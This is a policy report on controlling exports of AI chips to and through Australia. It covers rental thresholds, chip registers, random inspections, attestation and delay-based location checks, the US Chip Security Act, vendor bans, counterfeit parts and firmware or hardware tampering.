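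A Chinese company could get around the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, because the chips would exchange data too slowly, but it could run finished models for its users or train five smaller ones. Each operator would see a customer below the threshold. To detect this, BIS, whose staff is already stretched, would have to combine the records of five companies, perhaps in five countries. It will probably depend on tips and on operators reporting themselves.

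Some would also argue that renting chips to Chinese customers is safer than shipping chips to them, because an operator in Sydney can cut off a customer's access in minutes, while nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai. Under the January 2026 terms in the Federal Register, the US will consider licences to ship H200s to China itself, and an H200 is as fast as an H100 and has more memory. It is hard to explain why 800 H100s in Sydney should worry Washington more than 800 H200s in Shanghai. BIS can answer that both need a licence and that it reviews both case by case, but an Australian operator may still question whether the effort of complying is justified.

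### The case for it

The argument for the rule is that controls on shipping chips make little sense if a company that cannot buy them can rent them instead. BIS says it wants to treat remote access more like physical shipments. It fears that Chinese companies will use the computing power to train models that help with weapons development, espionage or cyberattacks. Anyone who supports the export controls has good reason to want this gap closed, since a model trained in Sydney is as useful to an army as one trained in Shanghai. The argument will not persuade those who think the controls are a mistake.

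The threshold also partly addresses the complaint about cost. Few customers in Australia are likely to need 760 H100s, and an operator should be able to find out who owns those customers. A Chinese-owned retailer in Sydney that rents 20 GPUs for a customer service chatbot falls far below the threshold, as does a university group with a Chinese partner.

The rule would be fairer if BIS did not require operators to comply until it had decided their applications, and promised not to take enforcement action against those that had relied in good faith on its earlier advice. BIS could make both changes after the comment period without allowing Chinese companies to rent more chips than they can now. Australian operators have until 19 January to request these changes.

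## Checking where a chip is: registers, inspections and location verification

An operator that limits a Chinese-owned customer to 750 GPUs may still be unable to show that the rest of its GPUs are in the building. Someone could have sold 50 of them to a trader last month. BIS could send an officer to count them, but it has few officers and many chips to watch.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten ways to start checking on exported chips within about a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could do some of the work itself and leave the rest to exporters or accredited auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. They chose methods that need few extra officials. The Trump administration has requested US$450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even that to be enough.

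| Method | What it can detect | What it needs | Readiness | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | A direct sale to a barred buyer | Invoices, shipping papers, warehouse records | Close to existing practice | Low |
| On-site inspections | Chips missing from a hall | An inspector, access, a list of serial numbers | In use | High |
| Remote video inspections | Chips missing or moved | Fixed, tamper-resistant cameras | Close to existing practice | Medium |
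| Video walkthroughs | Chips missing from a hall | Staff with a camera, an auditor on the line | Close to existing practice | Medium |
| Random return requests | A chip the owner cannot produce | A chip register, secure storage | New | High |
| Delay-based location checks | A running chip that cannot show it is near its declared place | New firmware, reference servers | New | High |
| Enhanced customer checks | Hidden owners | Ownership records, screening software | In use | Medium |
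| Audits of customer checks | An exporter that skipped its checks | Accredited auditors | Close to existing practice | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | A customer with no plausible need for the chips | Public business records | Close to existing practice | Low |
| Audits of computing power provided | A customer that used more than it was allowed | Billing and usage logs | New | Medium |

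The ratings are based on the authors' judgement, not on tests. "High" is meant for methods that even a state-linked buyer would find difficult to evade. That rating seems generous for delay-based checks, since the paper describes several weaknesses in them.

The last four methods in the table are about customers, and they overlap with the checks that BIS now expects of data centres. Audits of computing power would add something, because they measure how much work a customer has done over a period:

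Operations = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

A customer that ran 750 H100s for 150 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and still be below the November rule's threshold. An audit would find the total in the operator's billing records, but it could only be a violation if BIS set a separate limit on total operations.

### A register of chips

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Without one, an inspector who counts 3,000 GPUs in a hall cannot tell that there should be 3,200.

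BIS already holds parts of such a register. Licence applications and export filings name the end user and give quantities, but they show what a buyer has received over the years rather than what it has now. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though it does require them, along with twice-yearly reports, from foreign data centres it has approved as "validated end users".

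Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to set up a central register that also covers re-exports, though they doubt that every reseller and foreign government would cooperate. The register would help even before any inspections. If companies in Melbourne and Jakarta both reported the same serial number, BIS would have reason to question them. With a register, BIS could also have looked up the Shanghai rack's serial number itself instead of relying on Gigabyte to match it.

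Australia would have to build a register almost from scratch, because customs and BIS have few records of individual GPUs there. The government could begin by asking importers and large operators for serial numbers on arrival, an inventory every six months and a notice of each sale. Large operators keep inventories anyway, so this should add little work for them. They would also have to report GPUs that they scrap or send back for repair, or the register would soon fill up with chips that look stolen.

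The register would itself need protection, since it would tell thieves and foreign intelligence services where the country's most valuable computers are.

### Inspecting at random

An on-site inspector compares serial numbers with the register, checks that the machines work and looks for moved labels. US prosecutors have charged three men linked to Super Micro over an alleged scheme in which non-working replicas with copied labels stood in for servers already shipped to China. Insiders allegedly staged a site visit in the Taiwanese case too. Visits also take a lot of staff time, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk exports.

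The inspector doesn't need to read every label. Suppose 1% of the registered chips are missing. A chip picked at random then has a 99% chance of being there, and the chance that 300 picks all turn out to be there is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times. In general, for a missing share p and n checks:

Chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If 1% of a company's chips are missing, about 300 random checks will find at least one missing chip with 95% probability. This works about as well for a fleet of 300,000 chips as for one of 3,000. If the company has shipped half its GPUs to China, five checks will expose it 97% of the time. If only 0.1% are missing, it takes nearly 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

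The formula assumes that the inspector picks each chip separately, but GPUs tend to disappear eight at a time, inside a server. If a company is missing four of its 400 eight-GPU servers, an inspector who picks 38 servers at random and checks all eight GPUs in each makes 304 checks but has only about a 33% chance of noticing. Picking 300 individual serial numbers at random from the register brings the chance back to 95%, but the inspector would have to visit more than half of the servers.

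The owner also must not know in advance which chips the inspector will ask for, or have weeks to prepare. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the US bill because it mentions "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The US Commerce Department could fix that when it writes the detailed rules.

Inspecting by video is cheaper than inspecting in person. An auditor in Canberra could direct a technician with a camera around a data hall in Perth and save a four-hour flight. AI can now generate convincing live video, so the auditor should make unpredictable requests, such as asking the technician to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can monitor a hall all the time, preferably with each camera in view of another, but someone has to pay for and install them.

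Random return requests would let BIS check chips without a site visit. BIS would pick a serial number from the register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip by courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would not burden data centres much, because they already replace faulty parts. In a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% a year needed replacing.

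The burden may be heavier than that comparison suggests. To remove one GPU, an operator normally has to shut down the server, which interrupts the other seven. In NVIDIA's newest racks, the GPUs share a board with a processor, so the owner would probably have to send the whole board. BIS could lend replacement chips, as the paper proposes, but 300 returns from one company would still be impractical. Five would be manageable and enough to expose a company that had sent away half its stock.

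Couriers could meet the deadlines in Australia's big cities, since the United States has an embassy in Canberra and consulates in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The authority to demand chips would be harder to establish. BIS can require buyers to hand them over as a condition of an export licence, but most Australian buyers don't need a licence. They might also object to handing expensive hardware to a foreign government. Defence Export Controls could receive the chips instead and send BIS the result, if Parliament gave it the power to demand them.

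### How a chip proves its identity

Someone can move a label from one chip to another. Attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographic proof of its identity and the state of its software, is much harder to fake.

At the factory, the maker gives each chip a private key, a secret number that is meant never to leave the chip, and certifies a matching public key that anyone may see. To check the chip later, a verifier sends it a new random number. The chip uses its private key to sign that number together with a summary of its firmware, the basic software that controls it. The verifier confirms the signature with the public key and compares the firmware summary with the versions the maker has approved. A recorded reply from an earlier check would fail because it would contain the wrong random number.

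A replica server with copied stickers cannot produce the signature, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation as confirmation. The system depends on the private key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

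An operator can also collect signed attestations from every running GPU over the network, which is much faster than reading labels. The signatures are valid wherever the chips are, so they don't show a chip's location.

### Measuring distance by delay

To learn roughly where the chip is, the verifier can time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The question has to reach the chip and the answer has to come back, so:

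Maximum distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Sydney, and a reference server there, at a known address, receives the chip's signed reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the server, so it could be in Canberra but not in Melbourne, Brisbane or any foreign country. A reply from Singapore, about 6,300 km away, would take at least 42 milliseconds. Real replies are slower, because light travels through optical fibre at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables don't run in straight lines.

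The calculation gives only a maximum distance. A chip close to the server can answer slowly because the network is busy or someone has deliberately delayed the reply. A slow reply therefore proves very little, and the verifier should repeat the test before calling an investigator.

Each millisecond the chip spends on the signature also adds 150 km to the maximum distance. This is one reason makers would need firmware that can answer quickly.

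Engineers have already built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than US$1 million to develop the firmware and between US$2.5 million and US$12.5 million a year for a network of reference servers.

A chip in a crate cannot respond to a delay check. Such checks would not have detected the servers that Malaysian customs found at the airport, and they would detect a shipment diverted on its way to Sydney only if somebody was expecting those chips to respond. The seller could set a deadline for the first response, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and ask questions if the chips had not responded by then.

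A chip smuggled to China probably won't respond either. In practice, the method mostly confirms that honest owners still have their chips and leaves investigators with a much shorter list of unaccounted-for chips, some of which will be broken or in storage.

### Where Australia would need reference servers

A single server in Sydney would not cover the country. Perth is about 3,300 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 33 milliseconds through fibre, and in practice probably more than 42. If a reply takes 45 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,750 km. That range excludes mainland China but includes Singapore and much of Malaysia, where someone could have taken the chip before sending it on.

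Perth would therefore need its own server, and so would Melbourne and Brisbane, where most of Australia's other large data centres are likely to be. For these cities, a limit of about 4 milliseconds would exclude other countries while still allowing for ordinary network delays. Canberra is close enough to use Sydney's server. Darwin would need a stricter limit, under 3 milliseconds, because Indonesia's nearest islands are less than 500 km away.

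NVIDIA runs the reference servers for its own system, so an Australian official using the results would have to trust the company. The government could ask an Australian organisation to run a few servers as well. AARNet, which connects the country's universities, already has equipment in the right cities. Having several operators would also make the system safer. Someone who gained control of one server could falsify its measurements, but they would conflict with those from the other servers.

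### The US Chip Security Act

Avellar and Grunewald's methods are proposals, but the US Congress may soon require some form of location checking. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

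The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as an on-site audit. The department decides which kinds are acceptable, so the law would not necessarily require delay-based checks.

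The department would also have a year to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, including when there were signs of tampering. Companies would get reasonable time for repairs. Another provision would allow but not require the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would in effect be a chip register.

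The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until about the end of 2030. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost to the US government at about US$12 million from 2026 to 2031. That figure does not include what chip makers and data centres would pay.

The Chip Security Act gained momentum after the Megaspeed affair. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a House leader released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, that it includes new chip-tracking requirements, and that the House could vote on it that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the requirements come from the Chip Security Act. It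 also mentions a US federal indictment alleging that Megaspeed helped divert chips to China, which the company denies. As of 9 December the defence bill had not become law. It probably will, since Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The chip provisions in the December text may differ from the committee's version.

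The committee's requirement covers chips exported to, or transferred within, any foreign country. It makes no exception for allies, so it would apply to a new server arriving in Sydney and to a used one that a Sydney company sells in Melbourne. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement could begin by December 2027, only months after Australia's own AI chip entries are likely to take effect.

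Australia might benefit from such mechanisms. In a draft filed with the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2025, the bill's supporters argued that they could allow more flexible export controls and larger, simpler shipments to partner countries. For Australian-owned companies, the main benefit would be a better chance of keeping their licence-free access if a diversion case were discovered in Australia.

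### What NVIDIA has built

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that it now plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use. The software estimates a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers, and the location feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. NVIDIA originally made the software optional for customers.

The American industry is less enthusiastic about a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that when he privately raised the technical safeguards with NVIDIA, its reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*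 (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account and adds that NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. NVIDIA's own product is better evidence, because a company that sells software to estimate where GPUs are cannot easily argue that this is impossible. It could still argue that the software is not reliable enough to be used to decide who has broken the law. That objection is more serious, and only independent tests could settle it.

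### Objections and replies

**Privacy.** Many Australian companies would dislike having an American supplier, and perhaps the American government, track where their computers are. Delay checks reveal fairly little. A chip may disclose only its general location, which Scher and Thiergart list as an advantage, and the verifier doesn't need to know what the chip is calculating. A register with street addresses is more sensitive, so Australia would have good reason to keep its own register and answer specific questions from BIS.

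Some government computers should not respond to location checks. The Top Secret cloud that Amazon will run for Australia presumably cannot exchange messages with a commercial server outside its network. Australian inspectors with security clearances could count its GPUs and certify the number without giving anyone the address.

**Security flaws.** A chip that responds to outside messages gives attackers something new to probe, and a mistake in the firmware could affect every GPU of the same model. Engineers can limit these risks. Avellar and Grunewald propose a narrow interface that handles only the verification messages and has little contact with the rest of the chip. In their design, the chip's owner or exporter starts each check when BIS asks, so a data centre would not have to accept unexpected connections from the internet. NVIDIA should still let outside researchers attack the firmware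 before any government makes the firmware compulsory.

**Remote shutdown.** Buyers outside the United States fear that a chip which reports its location could also be shut down remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such functions. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in a kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

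A location check requires only a query and a reply, not the power to turn a chip off. Fear of such a power has some basis, though, because some researchers want chips that enforce rules. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal called FlexHEG, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip could control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. One version has an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

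NVIDIA writes the firmware, so a future update could add functions that an Australian hospital or bank never agreed to. Owners could insist on approving updates and having an independent expert review the location code. The Australian government could also ask the US government for a written promise that the mechanism will never disable a chip. Even then, owners would still depend on American suppliers, who can already refuse to sell spare parts or provide updates.

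**Tampering.** Scher and Thiergart think location checks on the chip itself probably need better protection against tampering than chips have had so far. How much protection they need depends on whom they are meant to stop. The Taiwanese scheme allegedly earned about US$36,000 per GPU. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would lose money if extracting a key cost more than that. A government laboratory might pay anyway, but it would have to do so for every chip it wanted to falsely place in Sydney. If the smuggler disconnects the chip instead, the register will show that it has stopped responding.

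**Older chips.** The requirement in the committee's version applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would not cover GPUs that stay in an Australian rack with the same owner. A firmware update could probably bring H100s into the location verification system. A100s would be harder to include, because NVIDIA introduced its current form of GPU attestation with the H100. If the Sydney company selling 20 A100 servers to Johor is still looking for a buyer when the requirement takes effect, it may have to rely on a physical measure, provided the Commerce Department accepts one. The servers hold only 160 GPUs, so an auditor in Johor could read every serial number in an afternoon and return unannounced a few months later.

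## Checking imported hardware: vendor bans, counterfeits and tampering

An auditor who reads the serial numbers of 160 A100s in Johor can confirm that the chips are there, but not whether anyone has tampered with them. Australian buyers face the same uncertainty when hardware arrives, because a server with the right labels can still contain worn-out parts, altered firmware or a chip whose maker takes orders from a foreign government. Australia has acted most firmly on the risk of foreign government control, beginning with its 2018 decision to keep Huawei out of 5G mobile networks.

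### The 2018 decision on 5G

In guidance issued on 23 August, the Australian Government (2018) warned mobile carriers that they might fail to protect their 5G networks if they used certain vendors. These were vendors that a foreign government could probably order to act against Australian law through "extrajudicial directions", which are orders given without going through a court. The guidance did not name any vendors, but Li and Dai reported that it excluded Huawei and ZTE, the two large Chinese equipment makers.

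Parliament never banned either company. The Telecommunications Sector Security Reforms, which took effect that September, required carriers to protect their networks from unauthorised access and to notify the government of changes that could weaken that protection. They also let the government demand information and, as a last resort, issue directions. The guidance told carriers how the government interpreted their duty to protect networks, and they concluded that they should not use either company's equipment.

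Carriers had previously allowed risky vendors to supply the "edge" of the network, the radios and other equipment that connect customers' phones, but not the "core", which controls access, routes calls and handles billing. In 5G, sensitive functions move out towards the radios. Mike Burgess was then head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. In *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner* (Burgess, 2018), he argued that a threat anywhere in a 5G network threatens all of it. He advised the government to exclude high-risk vendors entirely.

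His agency had first looked for a way to use the equipment safely. The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020), written by a member of the team, describes the attempt. The team wrote pages of security measures, then considered what it could do if it had China's legal power to direct a 5G supplier. It concluded that it could get into the network undetected. Inspecting the software would not help much, because the supplier keeps sending updates and the code running on the network may no longer be the code that inspectors approved.

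In 2010 Britain set up a centre, paid for by Huawei, to test the company's products. By 2019 the centre's oversight board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The centre had found many flaws, but British officials attributed them to poor engineering, not Chinese sabotage. In January 2020 Britain capped Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of its networks at 35%. That July, after new US sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chips, Britain ordered carriers to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

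The Australian decision concerned who could order the manufacturer to add a flaw later, which testing a carrier's current equipment cannot show. ECIPE's *5G and National Security* objects that this kind of screening judges foreign governments, not vendors. That is a fair description, and Huawei could not have passed by writing better software. But it is a weakness only if one thinks Huawei could have refused an order from Beijing.

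The position has barely changed since. In updated guidance, the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025), part of the Department of Home Affairs, still gives no list of vendors or countries. The Centre accepts that some exposure "may be unavoidable" because a few companies dominate the market for certain components. The carriers' duties moved into the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (SOCI Act) in April 2025.

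### From 5G to everything else

Federal departments were slower to examine their own equipment. In 2023 an opposition senator's audit found more than 900 Chinese-made cameras and other security devices at government sites, and departments began removing them. The Record's *Australia instructs government entities to check for tech exposed to foreign control* reports that in July 2024 the government ordered its more than 1,300 entities to find any hardware or software that foreign states could control or manipulate.

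Officials use the term foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) for a foreign government's ability to direct a vendor through ownership, the laws of the vendor's home country or less formal pressure. The Department of Home Affairs' *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI) Risk Assessment Guidance* gives buyers a questionnaire that takes 60 to 90 minutes, followed by a full risk assessment if the answers warrant one.

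One question in the Department of Home Affairs template is whether the vendor's real owner appears to be controlled from a jurisdiction linked to economic coercion, intellectual property theft or technology transfer campaigns against Australia or its closest intelligence partners. If so, the buyer skips the questions on state ownership. Huawei says its employees own it, which outsiders have debated for years, but an Australian official filling in the form would not have to settle that question.

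The guidance is voluntary for private companies, but federal buyers have had to follow it since July 2025 for technology that handles official or classified information, according to Pollock's *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement* (2025). Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) reports that departments also had to remove every product on a government "Deny List" by 31 October 2025.

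The government has a process for reviewing technology vendors in the wider economy but few means of acting on the results. The Department of Home Affairs' *Technology Vendor Review Framework*, completed in December 2024, creates no new legal powers, and the department says it did not set up the framework to ban any vendor. The framework is secret, which may protect intelligence but also means that a company about to spend A$50 million on servers cannot check its choice against the government's criteria.

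The government already has one relevant power. Section 32 of the SOCI Act lets the Minister for Home Affairs direct a critical infrastructure company to do or stop doing something. The minister first needs an adverse security assessment from ASIO, the domestic security agency, and must be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could deal with the risk. *Simpler framework, stronger ministerial power* (Lane, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for disobeying a direction at A$412,500, about what one eight-GPU server costs. The government has proposed raising the maximum to A$3.3 million.

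It has also proposed a power aimed at vendors. A March 2026 consultation paper from the Department of Home Affairs gives the hypothetical example of a popular router brand with an undocumented remote access function, whose maker refuses to let anyone verify the firmware. The minister could order a whole sector to stop buying the routers, isolate them or remove them by a set date. If removal would take too long, operators could use extra monitoring and independent checks in the meantime.

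Data centre and cloud companies worried about the effect on customers who rely on the affected machines, and other respondents feared higher prices and fewer suppliers. The Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers in Part 3* describes the resulting proposal, which would require the minister to consider costs, competition and alternative products, and to consult vendors named in a direction where practicable. It would also protect companies that complied in good faith from damages claims. These seem like sensible limits on a power that could make a data hall full of servers unusable.

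### Could an Australian company buy Chinese AI chips?

No Australian law generally forbids importing them. What a buyer has to do beforehand depends on what kind of organisation it is.

| Buyer | Main Australian rule on a Chinese AI server |
|---|---|
| Ordinary private company | No general ban, and only voluntary guidance |
| Large data centre under the SOCI Act | A general duty to manage supply chain risks |
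| Electricity, gas or water operator | A duty to address foreign control risks by June 2027 and to assess each major supplier by June 2028 |
| Mobile carrier | The 5G guidance, if the server helps run the network |
| Federal department | A mandatory foreign control assessment, plus the Deny List |

The supplier assessments for electricity, gas and water come from rules that began on 10 June 2026. The rules cover nine types of infrastructure, listed in the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*, but not data centres. This omission is odd because a single data centre can hold the systems of several electricity companies. According to *SOCI Enhanced CIRMP Rules require strategic thinking* (Mellis and Masila, 2026), the operators covered must identify the foreign laws that bind each major supplier and how much access and control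 the supplier has.

The government's online register marks these amending rules as no longer in force after 7 September 2026. This is probably an automatic repeal rather than a change of policy, because Australian law normally repeals an amending instrument once its changes are part of the main rules. An operator should still check the current version of the main rules.

American law is the bigger obstacle for an ordinary company. The US warning of May 2025 concerned General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item they know was involved in an export violation. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that advanced Chinese chips are probably designed with American software or made with American machines, so US rules cover them. Making or delivering them would then usually have required a licence, which BIS presumed nobody had obtained. Someone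 who knowingly uses such a chip, even in Australia, may therefore commit a second violation.

BIS named three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but applied the same reasoning to other Chinese-designed chips above its performance thresholds. It softened its wording after Beijing protested but kept this reasoning. BIS also said it would not pursue people who obtain the chips only to analyse them, for example by taking them apart.

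There appears to be no public case of the United States punishing a foreign company merely for running an Ascend server, but the warning still had an effect. A week after it came out, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using Ascend servers, and her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. Few Australian cloud companies would ignore the warning, because they would be risking their supply of NVIDIA chips for a cheaper server.

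Supply is limited too. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. Chinese production has probably grown since then. If Chinese chips become cheap and plentiful, Australian firms will have a stronger reason to test the American position.

The 5G reasoning applies only partly to AI servers. A mobile network has to be connected to everything, and its supplier needs constant access to maintain it. An owner can run an AI server behind a firewall, with no direct connection to the internet, and install updates only after examining them. This limits what a hostile manufacturer could do, but the manufacturer could still make the chip return wrong answers or fail on a certain date. A university that runs public weather data on an isolated Ascend machine takes a much smaller security risk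 than a hospital that processes patient records on one, though both would have the same problem under US law.

### Counterfeit and recycled parts

Avoiding Chinese vendors does little to keep out fakes, because counterfeiters put trusted names on their products. Fakes mostly enter through brokers and online marketplaces, especially when the real product is scarce. A counterfeiter may sand the markings off a cheap chip and print those of a more expensive one, or remove a used chip from a scrapped board and sell it as new.

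In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that it had set up a fictitious company and bought 16 military-grade parts through online trading platforms, none of them genuine. Laboratory tests found 12 to be suspected counterfeits. The other four were supplied under part numbers that the auditors had made up. The result is strong evidence that those sellers were unreliable, but because the auditors deliberately asked for rare or impossible parts, it gives very little indication of the share of fakes in the whole market.

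The laboratory ran several tests because a good fake can pass any one of them. Solvents can reveal a repainted surface. X-rays show whether the silicon inside has the right size and wiring, if the inspector has a genuine part for comparison. If doubts remain, a technician can open the package and read the markings on the die, but this destroys the part.

Counterfeiters also fake whole machines. An American dealer, Onur Aksoy, imported tens of thousands of old or low-grade network devices from China and Hong Kong that had been altered to look like new Cisco products. Some ended up in hospitals, schools and US military systems. A court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2024. In another case, a company learned that two of its Cisco switches were fake only when a software update stopped them working. The security firm F-Secure took them apart in 2020 and found circuits that bypassed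 Cisco's authenticity checks, but no backdoor.

Buyers of AI servers are more likely to receive a worn chip than a completely fake one. Attestation will quickly expose a cheaper GPU sold as an H100, but a worn H100 will pass because it is genuine. To check for wear, the buyer can run the chip at full load for a day or two and read its internal error records. The chip replaces faulty rows of memory with spare ones and counts the replacements, so a "new" unit with many replacements has probably spent years in a data centre.

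Usage records can be false too. In early 2025, buyers of supposedly new Seagate hard drives discovered that someone had reset the standard usage counter, so checking that counter alone would not have shown that the drives were used. A second, less well-known log inside the drives showed that many had run for more than 15,000 hours.

### Altered firmware

Firmware can change after a genuine server leaves the factory, whether in a warehouse, at a repair shop or in the hands of a previous user. The most attractive target is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that lets administrators restart a server or reinstall its software remotely. It keeps working when the server is switched off, and security software on the main processors can't monitor it.

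In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the controller's firmware and returned the server. When Eclypsium rented it again, IBM had deleted the extra user account Eclypsium had created, but the altered firmware was still there. A hostile tenant could have left malicious firmware for the next customer. The second-hand GPU servers that Australian hosting companies buy and sell could also carry malicious firmware from one owner to the next.

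The usual defence is signed firmware. The maker calculates a short fingerprint of the approved code and signs it with a secret key, and the server refuses code whose signature does not match. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, so the check should catch every alteration, but the software doing the check can have mistakes. In 2025 researchers at the security company Binarly showed how to get modified firmware past the checks on some Super Micro boards. The firmware file contained the list of sections to be checked, so an attacker could direct the check to an untouched copy of the original code. Super Micro had already tried to fix a similar flaw found by NVIDIA researchers.

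Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often buyers catch altered firmware. A buyer can reduce the risk by erasing the firmware and installing a fresh copy from the maker before connecting the server to a live network. The buyer should also compare firmware fingerprints using a tool outside the server, because a compromised controller can falsely report that the firmware is unaltered.

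### Malicious circuits

A deliberately added circuit is the hardest thing to find. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny spy chips on Super Micro boards used by Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. An inspector could at least find an extra component on a board by comparing photographs and X-rays of the board with those of a trusted one.

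A malicious circuit inside a chip could come from a dishonest designer, from circuitry the designer bought from another company, or from the foundry. University of Illinois researchers showed in 2008 that adding only 1,341 logic gates could let an attacker log in to a computer without a valid password. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss such a circuit if only a secret 64-bit number activated it, because a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

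Some researchers look for extra power use instead. In simulations published in 2007, an IBM team could detect added circuits as small as about 0.01% of the chip. For an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, that would be about 8 million, far more than the Illinois circuit, which needed perhaps 10,000.

In 2023, a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy reported the best public test of direct inspection. One group made 40 small changes to the designs of four chips. The other photographed the finished chips with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with the designs. The second group found 37 of the changes. The three it missed were all on the chip made with the newest of the four manufacturing processes, a 28-nanometre one. It also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million basic circuit blocks.

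That is an impressive result for simple chips, but it would be very hard to repeat on an H100. If the H100 has around 4 billion such blocks, which is only a rough guess, the same error rate would produce:

4,000,000,000 × 500 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 1.3 million false alarms

The H100's circuits are also much finer than 28 nanometres, and the inspection destroys the chip, so a clean result covers only the chip that was inspected. Above all, the inspectors would need NVIDIA's secret design files. Australian buyers cannot realistically check an advanced GPU for malicious circuits, so they have to trust NVIDIA and TSMC, which would lose a great deal if anyone found one.

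### Records that help a buyer

A Brisbane hosting company buying 20 eight-GPU servers from a broker can do most of the useful checks in a week if it asks for the right records before it pays.

The company should start with the chain of sale. A certificate of origin gives the country where the goods were made, mainly for customs purposes. It is of limited use because an H100 server may contain Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory and get its final assembly in Mexico. A certificate of conformance from the manufacturer is better because it can link serial numbers to a factory order. The company should confirm those numbers directly with the manufacturer, since a counterfeiter can also forge the certificate.

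A component list shows the company which parts and software are inside the hardware. In June 2025 the US cyber security agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in management firmware written by AMI. Several server makers use that firmware under their own brands, so an owner who knew only the name on the case might not have realised that the warning applied. In September 2025 Australia and partner governments endorsed wider use of software component lists. However, these lists depend on the supplier's honesty, so they won't reveal a spy chip that the supplier is hiding.

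Tamper-evident seals can reveal interference during shipping. Files leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed US intelligence officers intercepting network equipment, installing implants and sending it on to the customers. Seals help against a careless thief, but researchers at American national laboratories tested hundreds of commercial designs and found that one practised person could defeat most of them quickly with simple tools. Numbered seals work better if the sender photographs them and sends the pictures separately. Because seals can be defeated, the Brisbane company should reinstall the firmware even if every seal is intact.

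ASD's *Information Security Manual* tells organisations to have equipment delivered in a way that protects its integrity, and to check that it is genuine and unaltered before accepting it. The government's ten Critical Technology Supply Chain Principles, which iTnews' *Gov unveils principles to help secure critical technology supply chains* describes as voluntary, are broader. They ask companies to know their critical suppliers, set minimum standards for transparency and consider how much influence foreign governments have over those suppliers. The principles are a reasonable guide for company boards but don't help technicians inspect deliveries.

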